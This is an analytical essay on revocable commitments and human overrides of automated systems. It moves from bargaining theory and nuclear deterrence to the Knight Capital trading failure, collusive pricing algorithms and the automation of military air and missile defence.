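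Since Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, economists have studied commitments that people can revoke at a cost. In his model, two people each demand a share of a sum of money. If the demands total more than the sum, each must either stick to their demand or bear a cost to accept what the other has left. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) found that a bargainer's share rises with the marginal cost of backing down, meaning the cost of each further concession.

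Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, works through a simple version. If two people are dividing $100 and each demands $60, their demands exceed the sum by $20. Someone who gives way gets the remaining $40, minus *k* dollars for each dollar of excess. If neither gives way, both get nothing. When *k* is above 2, giving way is worse than getting nothing, so each person sticks to the demand. A penalty for using an override commits an officer in the same way.

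Smaller costs help too. In Dutta's equilibria, if *k* is 1 for both people, each can get between a third and two thirds of the money. If the first person's *k* rises to 3, that person gets between 60 and 80 per cent.

In the model, greed can also strengthen an opponent's commitment. If the second person demands $90 and the first demands $30, the overshoot is again $20, but the first person could now get only $10 by giving way, so a *k* just above 0.5 is enough to make that person stand firm. Similarly, an officer has less reason to stop a response the more B has taken. With *C* at 100 and *K* at 50, the officer stops it only if what B has taken is worth less than 50 to A. Raising the penalty lowers the amount B can take without punishment.

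B can respond by taking small pieces, each below the limit. Schelling's remedy was to divide the threat too, into small punishments that the threatening side would have a reason to carry out as lessons. But a government cannot divide a nuclear war this way.

Crawford assumed that neither side knows how costly backing down will be until after the demands, when each learns only its own cost. Both may then find the cost too high to back down. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, reports that Crawford found this danger hardest to avoid when high costs are unlikely. In Dutta's own version, if each side has a one in five chance of a prohibitive cost, both may demand 60 per cent, and 4 per cent of the time both get nothing. People take a bold position more readily when they can probably abandon it, and two governments that each trust their override might do the same. But these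 models do not include false triggers, so they give no guidance on safety.

### Several officers, deadlines and pauses

| Design | Credibility | Safety | What a rival can try |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer judges only the facts | Improves only if the officer will not lie | Good if the officer has independent evidence | Deceive, bribe or frighten the officer |
| Several officers must all agree to stop | Improves if they disagree about restraint | Worsens with each added officer | Win over every officer |
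| The override expires after a set time | Improves only if the time is very short | Errors found late go uncorrected | Press hard before the deadline |
| Using the override after real defiance carries a fixed penalty | Improves as the penalty rises | Worsens as the penalty rises | Create doubt, or help the officer escape the penalty |
| The officer can pause the response but not cancel it | Survives if the response resumes by itself | Good if waiting brings better evidence | Attack the waiting forces |

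Requiring several officers to agree before stopping a response can keep them from correcting errors as well as from acting on second thoughts. Suppose each of three officers would independently choose to stop a response nine times in ten, whether the trigger was real or false. If all three must agree, they stop only 73 per cent of responses, again whether the trigger was real or false. The threat becomes more believable, but the share of false triggers that go uncorrected rises from 10 per cent with one officer to 27 per cent with three.

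Requiring all three officers to agree before stopping a response works better if they agree about facts more than about restraint. If each officer would stop 95 per cent of false triggers but only half of the responses to real defiance, the three together would stop 86 per cent of false triggers and one in eight responses to real defiance. To achieve this, a government might include an officer from the ally that the threat protects, who has less reason to let the defiance go unpunished. But a saboteur trying to start a war with a false trigger would need to silence only one of the three.

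A deadline meant to prevent second thoughts tends to prevent error correction first. An officer who wants to avoid a war can decide to stop the response in seconds, whereas checking a suspicious signal takes minutes. A two-minute limit would therefore leave the officer plenty of time to hold back but little time to correct an error.

Delay can also make a commitment credible. Schelling described American negotiators whose position Congress had fixed by law. If Congress would clearly not meet again in time to change the law, the other side knew that the negotiators could not give way. A government could likewise require a day's notice to switch off an automated system. It could then retire a system that had become unreliable, but nobody could use the switch to stop a response due in ten minutes, even if the trigger was false.

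A pause comes closest to letting an officer correct errors without allowing second thoughts, because waiting lets instruments, rather than the officer, establish whether an attack is real. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive. If a machine reported incoming missiles, an officer could pause the response for an hour, after which it would go ahead only if instruments had detected nuclear explosions. The officer could prevent a launch on a false warning but not retaliation for a real attack. The officer would have to be limited to one pause, since anyone who could renew it indefinitely could cancel the response. The Soviet Perimeter system also waited for explosions, though its duty officers then had to decide whether to launch.

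Delaying a launch is practical only if the weapons can survive the delay. The United States adopted a policy of launching under attack in 1979 because it feared that a Soviet strike would destroy its Minuteman missiles in their silos, according to War on the Rocks, which set out a proposal to retaliate only on evidence of an attack. The forces must also be able to act promptly when the pause ends. The 2010 American review of nuclear policy, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes, concluded that lowering the readiness of missiles could tempt an adversary to attack before the missiles were ready again. Submarines at sea are much less exposed to this problem.

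### Knight Capital and the power to halt trading

In financial markets, the power to stop a trading program is separate from the power to undo its trades. On 1 August 2012, that difference mattered to Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and a setting that Knight had reused activated an old function on that server. The function no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets.

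People at Knight had chances to stop it. Before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff then watched an enormous holding build up in an account whose $2 million limit was not linked to any automatic block. The firm had no procedure for halting the system that sent the orders, so trading continued while technicians looked for the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then developed the same fault.

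American rules already required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under them. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of an EU regulation, explicitly requires an investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, as an emergency measure. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), called this "kill functionality" essential when an algorithm does not behave as expected.

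The firm can use this power without proving that anything has gone wrong. Exchanges have less freedom to cancel other people's orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reproduces, lists the cases in which an exchange must be able to do so, such as when an order is an erroneous duplicate or when a member cannot delete its own orders for technical reasons.

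None of this creates a credibility problem, because an ordinary trading firm is not trying to frighten anyone into doing something. An unexecuted order is an offer, and other traders know that the firm may withdraw it. If Knight had halted its program after one minute, its rivals would not have learned that they could safely take advantage of it in future.

Traders do need to rely on completed trades, so the rules for cancelling them leave much less room for second thoughts. After the flash crash of May 2010, exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those before the fall. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, said in *Opening Statement at CFTC-SEC Joint Advisory Committee Meeting* that the process for choosing that threshold had been neither clear nor transparent, and had left investors unsure what would happen next time. Anyone buying in a crash would have to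 allow for the chance that officials would cancel their best trades and let the bad ones stand. The SEC and the exchanges therefore proposed clearer standards and less discretion.

Those standards left Knight with large losses, even though nobody doubted that its trades were mistakes. Schapiro refused to go beyond the rules. According to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, she saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology. Other firms had to rescue the company, and its shareholders lost 70 per cent of their equity.

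FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, sets the current rule for trades made away from the exchanges. The rule, *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, shows how an override can correct errors without relying on one person's honesty. In normal trading hours, a firm that blames a technical fault must certify that the fault was genuine, and the trade must also lie outside published price limits. An official with no stake in the trade decides, usually within 30 minutes. Because a firm cannot change the recorded price, lying about a fault is not enough to cancel a trade it regrets.

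An automated threat could use the same principle by requiring both an officer's certificate and an independent measurement for an override, such as one showing that no explosion had occurred. Like the trading rule, this would leave some genuine errors uncorrected. That is acceptable in markets because a mistake may ruin one firm without ruining the others, but a government would find it harder to accept an uncorrected nuclear launch.

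Pauses also work more easily in markets, because halting trade in a share for an hour does not expose it to attack, as an hour's delay might expose a missile. After the flash crash, exchanges began to pause trading in any large company's share that moved 10 per cent in five minutes, which gave new buyers and sellers time to arrive. Too many pauses can cause problems, though. Price limits triggered 1,529 halts on 24 August 2015, and the exchanges then planned to reduce the number, Markets Media reported.

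## Pricing algorithms and manual price changes

A shop can use a pricing program to influence rivals, which Knight Capital did not do with its trading program. Suppose a program always charges 1 per cent less than the shop across the road. Once the other shop works this out, it has less reason to cut its prices, because a cut will win few customers. The program amounts to a threat to start a price war automatically. If a manager can change the price by hand, the other shop may expect the manager to end the price war.

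Pricing differs from nuclear deterrence in who pays when the threat works. Both shops keep their prices high, and their customers pay them.

### A firm that reacts fast and cannot change its mind

The economists Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, study two firms that sell similar products. One firm, the rival, sets its price at the start of each period, say each hour, and cannot change it until the next. The other firm has an algorithm, which posts a price at the same moment, then observes the rival's price and answers it before the period ends. Three quantities describe the algorithmic firm:

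- α (alpha), its speed advantage, is the share of the period that remains once the algorithm has answered. A firm that can update its price every 15 minutes, against a rival that updates every hour, has an α of three quarters.
- γ (gamma) is the chance, in each period, that the firm stays locked to its algorithm and nobody can change the algorithm or the price by hand.
- β (beta), the discount factor, is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth to the firm today.

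A manager gets the chance to step in with probability 1 − γ, so γ measures how far the firm has given up its override. Only the product βγ matters in the model, and Brown and MacKay call it commitment. If prices change daily and the firm reprograms its algorithm once a month on average, γ is about 0.97.

Brown and MacKay assume that the rival considers only the current period. This rules out ordinary collusion, in which each firm keeps its price high because it fears a price war later.

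In the numerical example, each firm sells a quantity equal to 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × the other firm's price, and has no production costs.

| | Algorithmic firm's price | Rival's price | Algorithmic firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speed nor commitment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Full commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Greatest speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 |
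| Perfect collusion, for comparison | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

With commitment alone, the algorithmic firm can post a high price and wait for the rival to follow part of the way, and with speed alone, it can wait for the rival's price and undercut it. Either ability raises prices a little, but the two together roughly double them. The algorithmic firm then earns 61 per cent more than under ordinary competition. It also earns more than its share of what the two firms could make by colluding, because the rival charges 2.15 and loses customers to it.

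### Why the rival does not undercut

The algorithm charges 1.93 if the rival charges 2.15, and (2 + *p*)/3 if the rival charges any other price *p*.

That formula gives the algorithmic firm's most profitable response to *p*. If it charges *x*, its profit is *x*(1 − 0.75*x* + 0.5*p*), which peaks where 1 − 1.5*x* + 0.5*p* = 0, or *x* = (2 + *p*)/3.

The rival earns 0.76 by charging 2.15, the price the algorithmic firm wants it to charge. If the algorithm kept its own price at 1.93, the rival could cut to 1.31 and earn 1.29. But the algorithm would immediately respond by cutting to 1.10, leaving the rival with only 0.75. The rival's best price cut is to 1.14. The algorithm would then charge 1.05, and the rival would earn 0.76, the same as it earns at 2.15. Brown and MacKay's algorithmic firm chooses its target prices so that the rival is just indifferent between charging 2.15 and cutting its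 price.

### What a manager's freedom costs the firm

The rival can believe the threat of this punishment even if a manager can cancel it, because a price cut is the most profitable response to the rival's own cut. The threat resembles Schelling's threat to fight back when attacked.

The manager instead weakens the firm's promise to leave the rival alone if it complies. If the rival priced at 2.15, a manager who could change the firm's price would cut it from 1.93 to 1.38, raising the firm's profit from 1.21 to about 1.44. The rival can foresee this, so it will not raise its price to 2.15. Brown and MacKay write that commitment lets the firm "tie its hands", in Fearon's sense of making it harder to go back on its word.

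A firm that cannot fully commit has to settle for lower prices, at which a manager has less to gain by cutting. Solving Brown and MacKay's equations for an algorithm that reacts instantly gives these results:

| Commitment (βγ) | Algorithmic firm's price | Rival's price | Algorithmic firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 1.27 | 1.51 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.13 |
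| 0.9 | 1.84 | 2.07 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 |

For a firm that values next period's profit almost as much as today's, βγ is nearly equal to γ. A manager who can step in every period therefore costs the firm 0.39, about a third of its profit. The loss is only 0.08 if the manager can step in half the time, and about 0.01 if the manager can step in a tenth of the time. So the firm can get most of the benefit of commitment while keeping some manual control, much as a penalty for using an override can commit an officer who still has the override.

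Customers gain more than these profit figures suggest. At a βγ of 0.5, both prices are about a fifth lower than with full commitment. This happens even if the manager never changes the price, because the rival only has to expect a cut.

The override matters more if the algorithm makes a harsher threat. Brown and MacKay also consider an algorithm that sells at cost, which is zero in the example, whenever the rival disobeys. The rival could then earn at most 0.33 by disobeying, so the algorithmic firm can demand more of it. With full commitment and instant reaction, the algorithmic firm's profit rises to about 1.49. But carrying out the threat would leave the firm with no profit, while a manager could earn 0.59 by raising the price to 0.89. Here the override weakens the threat itself, as it does when an officer can cancel a nuclear response.

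A milder rule, under which the algorithm instantly matches the rival's price, needs less commitment. The rival knows that both firms will end up at the price it picks, so it picks the collusive price of 2. Brown and MacKay find that this happens at any level of commitment when the firms are identical. A manager responding by hand would prefer to charge 1.33, which earns 1.33 instead of 1.00, so the firm has to leave the response to the software.

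### Rivals who have never heard of the rule

A pricing algorithm can raise a rival's prices even if the rival doesn't know about it, unlike the secret doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which could not work as a deterrent. Brown and MacKay simulate a rival that knows nothing about the algorithm. It tries prices and moves in whichever direction raises its profit. The algorithm changes its own price in proportion to the rival's, so a low price earns the rival less than it otherwise would. In a simulation with an α of 0.7, the two prices settled above the competitive level after about 20 periods. With instant reaction, the rival ends up charging 1.73, compared with 1.00 if both firms set prices at the same time.

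A rival can learn about a pricing threat in this way because the firm can carry it out many times at little cost, whereas no government could let a rival learn about its nuclear threat by trial and error. However, the simulated rival learned from a firm that never changed its rule, and a manager who kept changing the rule would make it harder to learn.

Some of Brown and MacKay's other assumptions favor the algorithm less than they seem to. A rival that cared about the future could still behave as described, though other outcomes would become possible too. The effect shrinks slowly as competitors are added, and with ten rivals prices are still 18 per cent above the competitive level. The exact figures come from one hypothetical market, but the firm's profit rises with speed and with commitment under much more general conditions.

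Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that fast online retailers respond quickly when slower ones change their prices. Some large retailers can update prices only once a week, and others several times an hour. Sellers tend to rewrite their pricing rules much less often than the rules change their prices. Some promoters of pricing software present the loss of manual control as a benefit. One web page that Brown and MacKay quote recommends a pricing tool because it "eliminates any rash pricing decisions".

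The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, has accused Amazon of exploiting rivals who leave pricing to software. *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) recounts the FTC's allegation that Amazon built a tool called Project Nessie to predict which competitors "would follow an Amazon price increase". In September 2024 a court refused to dismiss the FTC's claim of unfair competition, but that decision did not establish that the allegation is true. If it is, a person at a competing store could have protected customers by noticing the increase and declining to follow it.

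### One seller who sets prices by hand

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) calculates how much difference one such person can make in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Prices run from 0, the competitive level, to 1. AI agents set the prices and keep them high by threatening one another. For example, every agent might charge 1 until somebody charges less, and charge 0 from then on.

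Then one seller drops its agent and sets prices by hand. Collina and colleagues assume that this person follows a "no-regret" strategy, which over time does about as well as the best fixed price would have. The seller soon notices that charging slightly less than 1 wins the whole market. The other agents retaliate, and the price falls.

The price does not always fall to 0, because the agents may use a gentler punishment. Collina and colleagues prove that if a seller with no more than the median profit makes the switch, the average market price can be at most (ln *N* + 1)/*N*, where *N* is the number of sellers. This limit is about 0.06 with 100 sellers and 0.33 with 10. With two it is 0.85, which hardly protects customers.

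The limit on the price falls as more people set prices by hand. If *M* sellers do so, the price can be at most *M*/*e*^(*M* − 1), regardless of how many agents remain. This limit is 0.74 for two people, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

The limit for several sellers holds whatever strategies the agents use, but the limit for a single seller holds only if the agents cannot identify who has switched. If they can adapt to that seller, the price can stay high in a market of any size. A lone seller who returns to manual pricing therefore protects customers best if competitors' software cannot trace the switch to that seller.

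Matthew Leisten, an economist at the FTC, is among the few theorists to include managers' oversight in a model of algorithmic pricing, in a 2024 working paper, *Algorithmic Competition, with Humans*. Collina and colleagues explain that Leisten's algorithms respond to the other sellers' prices in a game played once, whereas their own agents respond to a long history of past prices. Brown and MacKay group the paper with studies of commitment in which no firm has a speed advantage. Their own example suggests that commitment harms customers much less when no firm has that advantage, though a different rule or market could change the figures.

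### People with a collusive algorithm at their elbow

The theories assume that people undercut when they get the chance. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* with 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Each participant ran one of two firms that sold the same product and had no costs. In each round, 60 computerised customers each bought one unit from the cheaper firm if its price was at most 4, and split equally between the firms if the prices matched. Everyone played five games, each with a 95 per cent chance of continuing after every round.

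The algorithm had learned its strategy by playing against other algorithms in simulations, and the strategy stayed the same throughout the experiment. The algorithm charged 4, the monopoly price, as long as both firms had charged 4 in the previous round. If the other firm undercut it, it dropped its price to 1. Once both firms had charged 1, it went back to 4.

This punishes undercutting enough to make it unprofitable. When both firms charge 4, each earns 120 per round. A firm that drops to 3 takes every customer and earns 180, but earns only 30 in the next round, when both charge 1. It earns 210 over the two rounds, compared with 240 if it had stayed at 4. If both firms left their pricing to the algorithm, they would stay at 4 indefinitely.

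Normann and colleagues divided participants into three groups of 100:

- One group set all prices by hand.
- Another could hand over pricing to the algorithm at the start of each game, and then had no say until the game ended.
- The last could ask for the algorithm's recommendations at the start of each game and override them in any round.

Between 45 and 86 per cent of participants used the algorithm, depending on the group and the game. Significantly more used it when they could override it. Earlier research outside competitive settings had also found that people are reluctant to trust an algorithm but willing to use one they can correct.

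In the first game, prices were highest in the group that could hand over control completely to the algorithm. Prices then fell in both groups that had the algorithm, and participants used it less. By the last game, participants who set all their prices by hand charged significantly more than either of the other groups. Normann and colleagues attribute the decline to repeated overrides and to players who deliberately undercut the algorithm's price, which gave other players less reason to use it.

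The override made the algorithm more popular without raising prices. But the experiment does not show that the override alone kept prices from rising, because prices also fell in the group that had to give up control for a whole game. Players in that group could refuse the algorithm at the start of each game and undercut somebody who had accepted it. Being able to refuse seems to have protected customers too.

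Customers also did worse when people set prices without algorithms. Two people who compete over many rounds can learn to keep prices high without help, and in this experiment they did so better than people with access to an algorithm built for the purpose. Mixing people with algorithms appears to have disrupted the cooperation that either might have managed alone.

Other experiments, in which the experimenters decided who used an algorithm, have had different results. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) found that prices in two-firm markets stayed the same or rose as algorithms replaced people. With three firms, algorithms weakened competition if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. Collina and colleagues cite another experiment, by Schauer and Schnurr, in which prices in mixed markets could fall below those in all-human markets because people and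 algorithms had trouble coordinating.

A firm that uses a pricing algorithm may benefit from it less than its competitors do. In an experiment in *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021), an algorithm set prices for one of three firms using a version of tit-for-tat, which copies what the others did last. Prices were significantly higher than in markets with only human sellers, but the firm with the algorithm earned significantly less than its two competitors. An algorithm that keeps prices high helps every seller in the market, but a manager who considers only the firm's own earnings may have good reason to override it.

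### When managers override, and with what effect

Managers outside the laboratory seldom describe an override as breaking a cartel. They usually think they know something that the software does not.

The most detailed evidence comes from hotels, many of which use revenue management systems that recommend a room price for each night and leave the decision to a manager. *Sharpen Your Pricing Skills* (2025), a set of training slides from the hotel marketing association HSMAI, says that managers override more than 40 per cent of these recommendations. The slides attribute this to people's roles in the organisation, doubts about the data, local knowledge, urgency and gaps that managers see in the system. They add that many overrides are biased, though not all are bad. A round number from training slides is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that managers regularly use their power to override.

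Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied detailed records of room prices and found that managers may ignore a correct recommendation when changing the price isn't worth the time and attention. The algorithm's designer doesn't have to make that effort and wants the price changed whenever that would raise revenue.

Suppose a manager ignores any recommended change smaller than €5, and the best change would be €4. The manager would ignore an accurate recommendation, so the software does better by recommending €5. The published version of *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* reports that in equilibrium the recommendations are strategically biased and that hotels end up with worse prices as a result. Garcia and colleagues also estimate what hotels could gain by automating prices fully. The gain would come from removing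 the manager's inertia, so it would go to the hotel and not necessarily to its guests.

At Zalando, a large European online clothes retailer, software sets most prices automatically and people intervene only to change them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues point out that research on algorithmic pricing has mostly ignored these interventions, and may therefore misjudge what causes the prices customers see. A person may know about a trend or fault that the algorithm has missed, but may also rely on an overly simple rule of thumb.

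Two experiments at the company covered more than 700,000 products, according to *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, a summary of the research. In one, the researchers used a forecast of profit margins to identify products where human intervention seemed likely to do badly, and blocked overrides on those products. Unlike a general ban, this left managers free to override prices on the others.

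An override also affects later prices, because pricing software learns from sales. If managers always reject prices above €100, the software never gets data on how many customers would pay €110. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of research by Maxime Cohen and colleagues, makes this point and concludes that human review can improve a firm's pricing or make it worse.

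None of these firms wanted their software to frighten competitors. They judged overrides by the effect on their own revenue, and by that measure some were clearly mistakes. Customers would judge them differently, since a manager who lowers a room price out of caution saves the guest money at the hotel's expense. But managers can also raise the software's price, or leave a high price in place out of inertia, so overrides do not always benefit customers.

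### The freedom to reject a recommended price

American authorities have begun to challenge pricing software that competitors share. The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords (*Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, a 2026 law review note). In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, the Justice Department argued that competing hotels had delegated their pricing to the same algorithm provider, Normann and colleagues report.

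A hotel or landlord accused of delegating its pricing to software can reply that its managers could reject any recommendation. How much this protects customers depends on what the managers do. Collina and colleagues' results suggest that prices could fall a long way if a few sellers in a large market reject the high price and charge less. But if all the sellers accept it because rejecting it is a nuisance, customers pay as much as they would if the software set the prices itself.

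The software's provider has a lot of influence over which of these happens, because it decides the default price, how much work it takes to enter a different one, and which rules a user can choose from. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), an experiment in which people designed their own pricing algorithms, the design screen let participants set a fixed price, keep the last one, move it up or down, or base it on the opponent's. A law that guaranteed only the right to reject a price would leave all these choices to the provider.

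It also matters how often managers can step in. In Brown and MacKay's example, if prices changed daily, letting the manager reprogram the algorithm once a month would hardly help customers, because a γ of 0.97 leaves the algorithmic firm with almost all of its extra profit. Prices would fall close to the competitive level only if the manager could step in nearly every period.

A regulator could instead slow the algorithm down. With full commitment but no speed advantage, the algorithmic firm's profit falls from 1.21 to 0.76, almost what it would earn under ordinary competition. This works even if managers never override the algorithm.

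Online marketplaces can already decide how often sellers may change prices and what software they may use. Brown and MacKay calculate what a marketplace would choose if it earned a share of sellers' profits. One that valued a dollar of benefit to customers as highly as a dollar of profit would allow neither speed nor commitment. If it valued customers half as much, it would give one seller a modest speed advantage, with an α of 0.23, and a γ of 0.71. A marketplace interested only in the two sellers' combined profits would choose an α of about 0.8. One that also sold its own products would be tempted to keep the fastest algorithm and the firmest commitment for itself.

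## Speed, jamming and cost as other reasons to remove people

In Brown and MacKay's pricing model, speed and commitment are separate advantages, and an armed force, like a shop, can want one without the other. A navy may take a sailor out of a decision because the sailor is too slow, because the radio link to the sailor keeps failing, or because crews are expensive. To outsiders, any of these can look like a government deliberately giving up its ability to back down.

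### A test for the motive

An owner who would want the person removed even if the rival could never find out has sufficient other reasons, so credibility is not the motive. If removal would be pointless without the rival knowing, the owner is doing it to make the threat credible.

Nobody can run this experiment, but the two motives lead to different behavior. An owner who wants a threat to be believed has to tell the rival about the machine, which is why Belyakov's 1985 paper on an automatic Soviet trigger mentioned notifying the adversary. An owner who wants speed need not disclose the machine and may prefer secrecy, since a rival who knows its rules can look for ways around them. Officials who promise in public that people remain in charge are telling rivals to expect an override, which would be odd if they wanted an automatic threat to be believed.

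The test is fairly crude. An owner with another good reason to remove people may still welcome the extra credibility, and officials may mention speed because it sounds more respectable than wanting to frighten people. The test also concerns only why the owner acted. A rival who thinks a machine will respond may be deterred whatever the owner intended.

| Case | Who can still intervene | Time to do so | Usual reason given |
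|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis and Patriot air defence | Crew members at their consoles | Seconds | Incoming weapons are too fast |
| Golden Dome interceptors in orbit (planned) | A supervisor, if the design leaves time for one | A few seconds at most | Too many missiles and too little time |
| Drones under jamming | The pilot, until the link fails | None after that | The enemy cuts the link |
| Automatic defence against cyberattack | Staff, who can undo a mistaken block | None beforehand | Attacks move at machine speed |
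| Launch on warning | The president, who must give the order | Minutes | Missiles in silos may not survive |

### Air-defence crews

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by Jacqueline Viteznik of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how little time the crews of the American Aegis and Patriot defense systems have. Supervisors of Aegis, which defends navy ships, can override its choice of weapon for each target, but they have only seconds between detection and firing. Patriot is an army system that defends places on land. In one of its accidents in 2003, the shooting down of a British Tornado jet, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. Viteznik writes that the operator was nominally in control but functioned as a witness.

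A crew under attack would want the faster system even if the enemy knew nothing about it. Nobody on a ship is reluctant to shoot down a missile that is about to hit it, so an attacker can count only on the crew being slow.

Officials give speed as their reason too. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then commander of NORAD, told senators that people should move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" so that the armed forces could decide at "the speed of relevance". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes this and a 2024 remark by Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who doubted that a person could still be in the loop for every autonomous decision. Neither remark mentions what an enemy would believe.

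Automation could also reduce staffing. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reported that Dan Wald, who directs AI work at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, said software recommending which missiles to intercept could cut a fire-control crew from a dozen to "two men in a can". Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) reported that the Army planned to start by defining what operators do at each terminal.

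If everyone works a 40-hour week, keeping twelve seats filled day and night takes about 50 people, and keeping two filled takes about eight. Most of the saving comes from removing the first ten seats. Cost is a good reason to have fewer people each watch more, but a poor reason to remove the last person who can stop the system. Cutting staff can still make an override less reliable, because each remaining person has more to watch.

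### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered the Golden Dome missile shield in January 2025. Its most contentious part would be orbiting interceptors that ram a missile during its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines burn.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that a defence against North Korean missiles could not work out where to aim until about 65 seconds after the launch of a liquid-fuelled missile, or 45 seconds after the launch of a solid-fuelled one. Firing at that moment would leave no time for a person to decide. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision would shorten the reach of a fast interceptor stationed near North Korea by 120 to 135 km. In the society's model of the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, that delay would leave nowhere safe to station the interceptor.

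A missile defence that uses interceptors in orbit needs more satellites if it takes longer to fire. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) consider delays of 15, 30 and 45 seconds between a missile's launch and the interceptor's firing. Russia's Topol missile burns for 186 seconds, and the interceptor they think most feasible flies at 4 km a second. An interceptor fired after 45 seconds has 141 seconds to reach the missile before it burns out and can cover 564 km, while one fired after 15 seconds has 171 seconds and can cover 684 km. The area within reach grows with the square of the distance, so firing after 15 seconds could require up to a third fewer satellites. A constellation could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so the saving would be large. But Stein and colleagues write that a 15-second delay leaves "functionally no decision time", and that the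 system might attack a peaceful space launch.

Advocates of automation cite these time limits. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argued that the shield's command system must decide without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerates.

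Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated, and what would happen once an adversary had learned what makes the system more automatic. An owner who automated to make its threats credible would want the adversary to learn this.

Golden Dome could still make American threats more credible in another way, because a shield that worked would reduce *C*, the loss from carrying out a threat. Suppose that yielding means a loss of 20, as before, and the shield cuts *C* from 100 to 15. Carrying out the threat would then be the smaller loss, so the officer would let the response run, and a rival would know it. The threats would become more believable without the removal of any override.

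The American Physical Society says people may see bargaining power and support for a pre-emptive attack as benefits of missile defence. But it expects American defences against even North Korea's long-range missiles to stay weak for 15 years. Guetlein has said that the United States will not build the orbital layer unless it is affordable and can be produced in large numbers, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*.

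### Drones under jamming and networks under attack

Jamming can remove a person against the owner's wishes. If a drone needs its pilot's approval to attack, an enemy who cuts the radio link in effect gains an override. The owner can remove that override by letting software finish the attack. A drone flying at 100 km an hour that loses its pilot 500 metres from the target then flies for another 18 seconds with nobody able to call it off.

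Both armies in the war in Ukraine have used software of this kind. Both have also flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect and which keeps the pilot in control until impact. An army that wanted to prove nobody could call back its drones would not use the cable. The motive is to hit the target, and the army might well prefer the enemy to keep wasting effort on jamming.

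In cyber defence, software can block malicious traffic in a fraction of a second, before anyone could approve it. The chair of a panel recorded in the Air and Space Forces Association's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* said that "machine tempo" was driving decisions in air, space and cyber operations. The owner of a system wants to block an attack whether or not anyone is watching, just as with shooting down a missile.

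Striking back is less urgent, since a counterattack seldom has to follow within a second. But in 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, said that the National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a program that could hit back without human involvement. He worried that it might strike a bystander, because attackers disguise their location. If he was right about the program, the agency was keeping it secret, so it could hardly have been meant to deter anyone. Speed would be a much weaker excuse for a state that announced automatic retaliation.

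### A five-second rule

Viteznik wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack itself. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover systems that stop incoming rockets and shells. The figure comes partly from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. In under three seconds, drivers could not form even a minimal picture of what was happening, and after about seven their understanding improved little.

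Viteznik accepts that the rule would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that attacked at machine speed. The size of the disadvantage depends on distance. A fighter flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 km in five seconds, which matters little to a battery that detects it 100 km away. Two groups of small drones that meet a few hundred metres apart might finish fighting in that time. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports experts' concern about "fast and reckless enemy AI agents". That concern applies most to such close-range fights, where commanders would probably use their waivers.

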